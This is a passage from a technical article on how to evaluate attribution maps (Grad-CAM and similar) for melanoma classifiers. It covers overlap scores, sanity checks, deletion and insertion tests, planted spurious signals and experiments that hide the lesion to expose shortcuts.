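| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | **20** | **16** | 2 |
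| C | 3 | **12** | **4** | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 |

Two of the usual scores compare sets of cells, so the evaluator first needs a cut-off that turns the map into a set. Keeping every cell with at least half of the highest value leaves five: B2, B3, C2, D3 and D4. Call this set $M$ and the expert's set $E$. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the cells they share by the cells in either set, and the Dice score divides twice the shared cells by the sum of the two sizes:

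$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap E|}{|M\cup E|}=\frac{3}{6}=0.50\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2|M\cap E|}{|M|+|E|}=\frac{6}{9}=0.67$$

Dice and IoU always rank maps of one image in the same order, since Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal, so a paper that reports Dice will seem to show better agreement than one that reports IoU for the same maps.

A third score, the share of attribution inside the mask, needs no cut-off. It adds up the values $a_i$ in the expert's cells and divides by the total:

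$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in E}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{20+16+12+4}{100}=52\%$$

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* uses a version of this for brain scans, where doctors look at several types of MRI image of the same tumour. It computes the share for each type and weights each share by how much that type matters to the model's accuracy. With a single photograph, the weights cancel, leaving the unweighted share.

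The cut-off can change the score substantially. At 60% of the highest value, four cells remain and Dice rises to 0.75. At 75%, three cells remain and Dice falls to 0.57. Evaluators should therefore set the cut-off before seeing the results, so that they can't choose it to get the score they want.

A different weakness of the share is that it depends on the size of the expert's region. These four cells are a quarter of the picture, so a completely even map would put 25% of its attribution in them, and 52% is about double that. If the expert had marked twelve cells, an even map would have put 75% there.

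Suppose a second dermatologist marks B1, B2, C1 and C2. The table compares the same map with both experts' marks. It also includes a filled-in outline of the mole and the second dermatologist's marks, each treated as a map.

| What the evaluator scores | Reference | IoU | Dice | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's map | First dermatologist | 0.50 | 0.67 | 52% |
| Network's map | Second dermatologist | 0.29 | 0.44 | 40% |
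| Second dermatologist's marks | First dermatologist | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Filled-in outline of the mole | Either dermatologist | 0.67 | 0.80 | 67% |

The filled-in outline scores best on every measure, better even than a dermatologist, although no network was involved. The network's map matches the first dermatologist better than a colleague does, yet it puts 28% of its attribution on the ruler.

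It is better to score the map against each expert separately and report both results than to merge the two experts' marks. The cells that either expert marked make up all six cells of the mole, so using them as the reference would outline the lesion instead of the checklist sign. The experts share only two cells, which are too few to describe the sign.

### What skin-lesion papers measure

Most papers on skin-lesion classifiers don't score their explanations. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) reviewed 42 studies from 2020 to 2023 that used explanations for networks trained on dermoscopic images. Only nine measured the explanations quantitatively. Of those that scored heatmaps, most compared the map with an outline of the lesion and counted how many important pixels fell inside it. Another 18 of the 42 papers showed heatmaps only as evidence that the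 classifier focused on the lesion, with no further analysis. Medical imaging as a whole may be little better. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* reviewed 102 works and found that 5% had both a computed score and an assessment by physicians.

Measuring overlap with the lesion helps identify maps that put most of their attribution on something else, such as a ruler. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues tried four heatmap methods on their own classifier, which had an AUC of 0.90, and many of the maps highlighted patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks. But a map that covers the lesion doesn't show which sign mattered, so high overlap is not evidence of a match with the ABCD rule. The same researchers complain that such an explanation amounts to predicting melanoma because there is a skin lesion.

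### How one study reached 93.6% agreement

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues went further than most of this literature by having two dermatologists grade individual signs, both in the 100 melanomas and in the maps of a network with an AUC of 0.94. The dermatologists graded asymmetry and border irregularity from 0 to 2. Equal grades counted as total agreement, a difference of one as partial agreement and a difference of two as none.

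Colour needed a different procedure because every heatmap is colourful. The dermatologists imagined where a heatmap should be bright, given the lesion's colours, and directly graded how well the real map's warm colours matched. Each method received 200 results for asymmetry, 190 for border and 200 for colour. The paper's counts add up as follows:

| Method | Total | Partial | None | Total plus partial |
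|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 236 | 316 | 38 | 93.6% |
| LIME | 210 | 320 | 60 | 89.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 216 | 303 | 71 | 88.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 189 | 321 | 80 | 86.4% |
| Score-CAM | 178 | 321 | 91 | 84.6% |

The paper's counts are safer to use than its percentages and text. For LIME on the border, it gives 6.84% for no agreement, but 32 of 190 is 16.8%. It also calls Grad-CAM the best method for colour, with 40% total agreement and 6% none, but those are Grad-CAM's rates for all three signs together. On colour alone, Grad-CAM had 69 cases of total agreement and 8 of none, while Eigen-CAM had 75 and 4.

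More than half of Grad-CAM's 93.6% is partial agreement, which is very easy to get on a three-point scale. Suppose every map received a grade of 1 for asymmetry and border, whatever the mole looked like. The mole's own grade is 0, 1 or 2, so the grades could never differ by two, which is what counts as "no agreement". These maps would score 100% on the two signs, while Grad-CAM, with 30 failures in 390, scored 92.3%. If the moles' grades were spread evenly over the scale, even random grades for the maps would differ by two in only two of nine cases, for an agreement rate of 78%.

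In practice, the same picture pasted over every mole could get that constant grade. Under the rules, a map scored 1 for the border if cold colours (blue or purple) covered more than half of the border. Blue usually stands for low attribution, so a border that barely affected the network's score could count as partly highlighted. A picture with a blue ring round the edge and one quarter unlike the others would score 1 for both signs every time.

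Eigen-CAM's map came close to being such a picture. The method never uses the melanoma score, so its map would be the same if the user asked why the network had *not* chosen melanoma. The dermatologists remarked that it drew a rectangle over the central area. The rectangle did badly on asymmetry, with 52 failures in 200, because it is symmetric and melanomas often are not. But it usually included the border and the abnormal colours. Eigen-CAM had 62 total agreements on the border, as many as Grad-CAM, and beat every other method on colour. It finished above Score-CAM, which does use the class score.

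LIME had the opposite advantage. Its irregular patches almost never form a symmetric map, and it had the most total agreements on asymmetry. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the agreement may only reflect how often melanomas are asymmetric. They make a similar point about Eigen-CAM and the border.

The choice of images limits the result further. All 100 were melanomas, so the study cannot show whether the maps would also appear to show an irregular border on a smooth, harmless mole. The network had also classified all 100 correctly, so the study did not examine maps for wrong predictions, even though the network wrongly flagged about a fifth of the other lesions in testing. Most of the background had already been removed, so the maps had few opportunities to highlight a ruler even if the original photograph contained one.

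The grading was careful in some respects. The dermatologists graded the photographs before they saw the maps and did not know which method had produced each map. This blinding was more valuable because both dermatologists were also authors of the paper. The paper states that the experiment could not show whether the methods and the experts were using the same features, and that knowing where a network "looks" does not reveal how it uses that part of the image. Its conclusion that the maps gave "trustworthy outputs compared to experts interpretations" is harder to defend, because the results support a narrower claim, that the dermatologists found Grad-CAM's maps more agreeable than most of the alternatives on melanomas the network classified correctly.

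### Four controls

An agreement score means little unless the evaluator knows what a worthless explanation would score. Four comparisons provide this baseline, using the same reference and scoring rules as the real maps.

| Control | What to score | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lesion mask | A filled-in outline of the mole | Covering the mole is enough to match |
| Random weights | Maps from an untrained copy of the network | The match does not depend on training |
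| Known shortcut | Maps from a network built to depend on, say, a ruler | The match does not rule out that shortcut |
| Misclassified images | The network's maps for its own errors | The match is no sign of a correct prediction |

The lesion mask is the easiest baseline to produce, and on the small grid it scored higher than the network's map. For graded signs, the equivalent is a fixed picture that the evaluator mixes with the real maps without telling the dermatologists.

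A developer can build a network with a known shortcut by pasting a ruler beside every melanoma in the training set and beside none of the harmless moles. The developer can then confirm that the network depends on the rulers by moving them from the melanomas to the moles and checking whether its predictions change. The share of such networks whose maps still match the checklist is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The earlier calculation had to use an assumed value of 80% for this share.

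Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also designed a task for which the right map is known. They joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the photograph from one group of objects. The trained network was correct about 77% of the time, and its maps correctly highlighted only the espresso.

Relying on a shortcut network that turns up by accident is riskier. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from moles and compared two that both had an AUC of 85%. One correctly identified a melanoma with 99.9% confidence. The other classified it as a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The corners very plausibly caused the error, but the evidence for this comes from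 the same maps whose accuracy is in question.

The same 30 networks provide a good example for the fourth control. All of them misclassified one harmless mole as a melanoma. The mole had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a marker of melanoma, and the Grad-CAM map covered nearly the whole lesion. A dermatologist grading that map against the checklist might well have recorded a match, even though the prediction was wrong. Such images need not be rare or odd. At least 25 of the 30 networks got the same 17 test photographs wrong, and three primary care physicians got only four, five and six of them right. An evaluator should score correct and incorrect predictions separately, for melanomas and for harmless moles, and check whether the agreement differs.

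### The random-weights test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test of attribution methods that uses random weights. The tester computes a map from a trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first, until no learned weights remain. After each replacement, the tester computes the map again and measures how similar it is to the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be based on what the network learned.

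In a companion test, the tester shuffles the diagnoses among the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of the shuffled diagnoses. This network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps don't depend on the relationship between images and diagnoses.

Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each step of the backward calculation, did not change however many layers were random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map to add finer detail. The crisp outlines in such pictures may therefore come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps most similar to the output of an edge detector changed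 least.

Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank image. Its maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the outline after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the correlation between the old and new values had dropped to zero almost immediately. The randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it, but the strong values stayed in the same places, so someone who looked only at the map's brightness would have noticed very little change.

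Young and colleagues ran the test on one of their melanoma networks, partly because maps that trace edges are easy to mistake for a dermatological finding. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. For Grad-CAM, SSIM fell by 23% at the first step and by 2% to 4% at each of the four later steps. They concluded that the maps depend on the network's weights, but it is less clear how large a fall is enough to show this. Maps from three fully trained networks with the same AUC differed from one another by about 20% on average, which is close to the 23% fall at the first step.

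*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used a more definite threshold for passing, the average similarity between 50 random pairs of maps from different images. It tested methods on two sets of chest X-rays. A method passes if randomising all the model's weights changes its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Grad-CAM passed on both sets, but so did Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that had failed the original test.

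One reason for such reversals is the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld point out that if a picture contains a single object on an empty background, an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, and a trained network should too. The two networks' maps will then be similar even if the method works perfectly. When they redesigned the tasks so that the picture held several objects or only part of one, Guided Backprop's maps did change between the untrained and trained networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that a failure on one task does not prove that a method ignores the weights in general. A dermoscopic photograph shows one dark mole in the middle of pale skin, so a failure on such images is hard to interpret.

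A pass is not worth much by itself either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise does extremely well. SSIM multiplies two fractions. One compares the average values of two map patches $A$ and $B$, and the other measures how far their values vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

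where $c$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this fraction nearly vanishes and the maps count as completely different. A method that produced fresh noise every time would pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradient maps are rather noisy, which may explain part of their success.

An accurate map, however, has to stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomized. If the early layers do not respond to smooth grass, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so an accurate map will leave the grass dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test should not be used to rank methods. In their experiments, Guided Backprop did poorly on this test but clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed.

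Researchers still use the test, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomising the weights of a newer type of image network. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but noise would also have produced low similarity.

These objections apply to using random weights to test the attribution method. They matter less for the control in the table, which measures only how well an untrained network's maps match the expert reference. If those maps land on the mole because it is the only object in the picture, the evaluator needs to know that. Suppose the trained network's maps have an average Dice score of 0.67 with the dermatologists' marks and the untrained network's maps have 0.60. Then training on diagnoses added 0.07, and most of the apparent agreement was present without it.

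## Testing whether the attribution map reports what the model uses

A map can pass the random-weights test by changing when the network's weights change, yet still rank the regions of a photograph wrongly. Comparing methods doesn't show which one is right. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues compared maps of melanoma predictions that their classifier had made with high confidence, reasoning that accurate methods should give similar maps of the same prediction, but the maps differed. Similar maps would have been weak evidence that the methods were accurate, because several methods can follow the same edges. A more direct test is to alter the regions that a map ranks highest and see whether the network's score changes.

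### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests, which are now the most common measures of faithfulness. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked group with a plain colour, run the network again and record its probability for the original class.
3. Do the same with the next group, and continue until nothing of the photograph remains.
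4. Plot the probability against the fraction of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Neither test needs an expert reference.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) explains that a deletion area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross means that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops responding to the bird. On a standard set of everyday photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues measured average areas of 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion with Grad-CAM. Their own method, which covers random parts of the image thousands of times, did slightly better on both, with a lower deletion area of 0.108 and a higher insertion area of 0.727.

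In an invented example, a photograph is divided into five equal regions: the mole's border, its centre, a ruler, healthy skin and a dark corner. The network gives a melanoma probability of 0.10 when all five are covered in grey. Uncovering the ruler adds 0.40, the border 0.30 and the centre 0.10, while the skin and the corner add nothing, so the probability for the complete photograph is 0.90. One attribution map ranks the regions, from most to least important, as border, centre, ruler, skin, corner, and another ranks them as ruler, border, centre, skin, corner.

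| Regions altered so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, border-first map | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deletion, ruler-first map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Insertion, border-first map | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Insertion, ruler-first map | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

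Each step accounts for a fifth of the picture, so it adds 0.2 times the average of the outputs before and after it to the area. For the border-first map under deletion, the area is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.36. A random order would average 0.50 on either test.

A dermatologist would prefer the border-first map, but the ruler-first map is more faithful on both tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.28 for the border-first map and 0.44 for the ruler-first map. The two tests mirror each other here because the regions' contributions are additive. In a real network the contributions interact, and the tests can disagree.

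### The choice of fill

Suppose the evaluator blurs each region instead of covering it with grey. Blurring removes everything that the border and the centre contributed. But the network still responds to the blurred ruler, which remains a pale strip, so the ruler's contribution falls only from 0.40 to 0.30. The border-first map then gives outputs of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and a deletion area of 0.51. The ruler-first map gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40, and an area of 0.55. In both cases the output then stays at 0.40. The border-first map now scores better, although the network, the photograph and both maps are the same.

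Petsiuk and colleagues chose their fills to avoid problems of this kind. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because the network might classify an oval piece of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. They noted that the blurred start gave every method a higher score.

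In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried 11 fills for deleted pixels, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The choice of fill greatly changed how the deletion test ranked more than 15 attribution methods. They also proved that this happens even for a linear model, which is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. For example, a bright pixel might have brightness 0.9 and weight 1, and a dark one brightness 0.1 and weight 3. Setting a pixel to zero removes its brightness times its weight, which is 0.9 for the bright pixel and 0.3 for the dark one, so a good map should rank the bright pixel first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, which is 0.5 for the bright pixel and 1.5 for the dark one, so the dark pixel should come first. Zero fill therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient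 by the pixel value, and noise favours plain gradients.

The fill can also produce an image unlike anything in the training data, such as a mole with a grey hole in it. If the melanoma score then falls, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar image. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance, in the network's internal features, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion rankings were more stable across fills, but Picard and colleagues consider this misleading because the test mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image look normal again.

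None of the existing fills removed information well while keeping the image ordinary. Software that paints in a realistic background can also put back what the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies huskies by the snow behind them. When the deletion test removes the snow, the software paints in more snow, and the score hardly moves. They instead compute a separate fill for each network, an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This fill gave a better compromise than the others. An evaluator who can't compute one can at least repeat the test with several fills and include a random ranking each time. If the order of the methods depends on the fill, the test has not shown which map is more faithful.

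### Faithfulness across skin tones

A map could also be more faithful for some patients than for others. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* (2026) calls the difference between groups the Explanation Faithfulness Gap and measures it with deletion and insertion areas on a diverse set of dermatology images. The study compared two foundation models, large networks pretrained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. PanDerm is a dermatology model, and DINOv3 is a general-purpose model trained on natural images. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found that DINOv3's accuracy differed by 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups, with a wide confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.31.

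With Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, DINOv3's maps differed significantly in faithfulness between groups, but which group's maps were more faithful depended on which of the two metrics was used. PanDerm showed no statistically significant faithfulness gap, and its accuracy also differed less between groups.

A difference in confidence can produce such a reversal. If every output in the five-region example were a third lower, the ruler-first map's deletion area would fall from 0.28 to 0.19 and its insertion area from 0.72 to 0.48, even though it ranked the regions just as well. A group of patients with these lower scores would therefore seem to have more faithful maps on deletion and less faithful ones on insertion. This example doesn't show that the same thing happened with DINOv3, but an auditor can rule it out by dividing each curve by the network's score for the complete photograph.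 A claim that explanations are fair across skin tones should name the model, the mapping method and the metric.

### Networks with a planted signal

Deletion tests compare maps with the network's response to damaged pictures. Researchers can also build networks that depend on a known feature and check whether the explanations reveal it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the case where an engineer receives a finished model and does not know that it relies on, say, a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

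The experiments used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each training set had an artificial signal added to one class only, for example to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

They then checked that the networks depended on the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the planted class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three signals.

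The study covered three families of explanation:

- **Attribution maps.** Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.
- **Concept scores.** A method called TCAV needs a set of example images for each concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". It finds the pattern of activity that those images produce inside the network and measures how far a class score changes as activity moves towards that pattern.
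- **Influential training images.** This method ranks the training images by how much giving each one more weight would change the network's error on a particular test image.

They measured the similarity between maps with SSIM, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a spurious network highlights only the planted signal. The table shows how closely the real maps resembled that ideal on hand X-rays that contained the signal.

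| Method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network, tag present | Network relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. With plain gradients, the highlighting was almost as strong in the second case. A developer who saw such a map could easily reject a sound network. The false alarms were worse on the dog photographs, where the plain-gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

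The blur hardly appeared in the maps, even though the researchers knew where to look. A blurred background has few edges, which may be why methods that tend to highlight edges miss it. In dermatology, slightly out-of-focus photographs from one clinic could be a comparable shortcut.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean images. High similarity means the maps would not alert the engineer to the tag. For the tag, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. The low figures are hard to interpret because maps from two normal networks also differ, and the engineer has no second network for comparison.

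TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if someone tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur, and its scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist did not indicate a problem. Influential images helped if the user chose a test image with the signal and noticed that the top-ranked training images had it too. Otherwise they could be falsely reassuring, because in a spurious network more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class, which normally looks like a good sign.

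Finally, 200 people rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told the model might rely on a planted signal. The table gives their median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
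|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its rating from 4 to 3. This is some evidence that people noticed something, but a 3 is far from a rejection, and influential images lowered the normal model's rating just as much.

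### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures have no clear zero point. In a toy task, heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. But Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities below 0.001 between images of random noise, so the same index needs a new baseline in every experiment.

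Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier. They trained 200 networks on simple computer-generated shapes, 100 that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced an explanation. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50%. The random heatmaps scored 51%.

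Real explanations did much better. On flat shapes, Integrated Gradients heatmaps scored 80% for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. Influential images scored 80% to 89%, and concept methods 71% to 74%. On rendered 3D shapes the heatmaps reached 99% to 100%, while the other two families mostly did worse than before. The classifier remained at least 98% accurate on 3D images that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the planted class, where Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps. (On flat shapes, accuracy for such images was only 59% to 69%.)

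These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who asked whether an explanation looks different enough to alert a person examining a single network. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contains any information that separates the two kinds of network, even if a person cannot see it. Their classifier also had a large advantage, since it had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the signal being tested for. A hospital evaluating a melanoma classifier has no such collection and could not build one without already knowing the shortcut.

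Only the spurious networks had trained on images containing the signal. The classifier's high scores may therefore partly reflect whether the signal was in a network's training images, rather than whether the network relied on it. Separating the two requires a third group of networks, trained with the signal spread equally over all classes.

### Later experiments with comparison networks

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues included such a group in *Feature salience* (2026). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it did not help distinguish the two animals.

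The maps barely reflected what each network had learned about the watermark. Five attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution whenever a watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its attribution, while its role in training (informative, or equally common in both classes) explained only 2% to 3%. Attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained without watermarks, and a simple edge filter produced similar pictures. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found therefore extend well beyond hospital tags.

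A second experiment more closely resembled the colour cast of a clinic's camera. Clark and colleagues darkened many pictures of animals and lightened many pictures of vehicles, and the networks learned to use the difference. Their AUC was 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with class. For four of the five methods, the attribution given to lightness depended on the test image's brightness and did not differ notably between networks that relied on lightness and networks that did not.

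Averaging over many images can recover some of the missing information. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested chest X-ray networks that detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. The suspect network was trained on data in which nearly all patients with effusion were of one sex and nearly all those without it were of the other. The researchers also trained a network on balanced data and another to predict the patient's sex.

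For each network, they ranked the regions of the image by average Grad-CAM attribution over the whole test set. They then correlated the suspect network's ranking with that of the network for predicting sex, after removing whatever the balanced network's ranking could explain from both. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 with another, so the suspect network's maps resembled those of the network for predicting sex. The correlation moved towards zero as they made the training data more balanced.

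The method works for cues that people cannot see in an X-ray, which is an advantage over inspecting maps one by one. But evaluators must name the attribute they suspect, have labels for it and train two extra networks. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes alternatives that group similar heatmaps without a named attribute, although a person must still decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a legitimate sign.

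### Accurate maps of unsound networks

Even a perfect result on these tests would not show whether the network is fit for use. In the five-region example, the ruler-first map scored better because the network relied on the ruler. If the developer retrained the network so that the border added 0.40 and the ruler 0.30, a border-first map could get exactly the same score. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) found this problem with recordings of chickens, where planted artefacts received fidelity scores nearly indistinguishable from those of real signs of disease.

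The tests also cannot distinguish a clinical sign from a shortcut in the same place. Covering the border also covers any ink drawn along it, so the deletion curve would be the same whether the network responded to the pigment or the ink.

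## Removing and inserting image parts to expose shortcuts

Deletion tests check how an attribution map ranks image regions. An evaluator who already suspects a shortcut can skip the map and test the classifier directly. A removal test hides part of the photograph, such as the whole mole, and measures how well the classifier still performs. An insertion test adds the suspected artefact to photographs that lack it and measures how much the classifier's scores change. If ink lies too close to a mole's border to be deleted separately, a clinic can photograph the same mole before and after marking the skin with ink.

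### Classifying melanoma with the lesion hidden

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained melanoma classifiers on photographs in which they had hidden the lesion. They made three altered copies of 2,594 dermoscopic images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection that much research on skin classifiers depends on. In the first copy, they painted the inside of each lesion black but left its silhouette. In the second, a black rectangle hid the silhouette too. In the third, they blacked out a square of at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of the 299-by-299 image.

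For each version, they trained new networks and tested them on images with the same alteration. They also took networks trained on ISIC images and tested them on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The table gives the AUCs.

| What the black area covers | ABCD signs destroyed | Tested on ISIC | Tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.863 | 0.835 |
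| The inside of the lesion | Colour, differential structures | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| A rectangle around the lesion | Also asymmetry and border | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| About 70% of the picture | Also diameter | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Networks trained and tested on completely black pictures scored 0.5, the same as guessing. With the largest box in place, the networks still did much better than chance. Bissoto and colleagues point out that these networks even beat the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists scored on 100 complete images from the ISIC archive. In another experiment, networks given only the dermoscopic structures marked by experts did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion.

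However, a black box still gives some information about the lesion it covers. The rectangle has the lesion's size and proportions, and its centre gives the lesion's position. Even the 250-pixel square gives some information about size, because lesions too big for it got a larger box. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), a follow-up, can be used to estimate how much this information helps the networks. The researchers replaced the background of every image with the same picture, the pixel-by-pixel average of the training set, and trained the networks again. With no skin, ruler or ink to use, the networks reached an AUC of 0.727 from the silhouette alone, 0.670 from the rectangle and 0.598 from the large box.

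A plain black rectangle therefore did as well as the dermatologists, so their score of 0.67 is a poor standard for these images. The drop from 0.711 to 0.598 is better evidence that the real background helps. Lesion size is a legitimate warning sign, but Bissoto and colleagues note that photographers follow no rule for keeping sizes comparable.

### A shortcut in the data and reliance in the network

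These networks were trained with the lesion hidden, so they had to use whatever else predicted the diagnosis. The lesion is better evidence. With the lesion intact and the background averaged out, the AUC was 0.815, well above what any network achieved with the lesion hidden. A network trained on complete photographs could rely mostly on the lesion, mostly on the background or on both, and the scores of networks trained on masked photographs don't show which.

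Bissoto and colleagues found signs that the two kinds of network work differently. They picked a photograph and listed the others with the most similar internal features. The network trained on complete photographs grouped pictures with similar oval outlines, whether the oval came from dark corners, a gel bubble, ink or the lesion itself. The networks trained with boxes grouped lesions by size and position. Hiding the lesion during training thus reveals a shortcut in the data. To find out whether a finished network uses that shortcut, the evaluator has to test that network without retraining it.

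The shortcut was harder to remove than to find. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artefacts by hand in both collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and adhesive patches. None correlated strongly with malignancy. Networks may combine several weak cues, but the researchers thought the shortcut more likely came from differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see.

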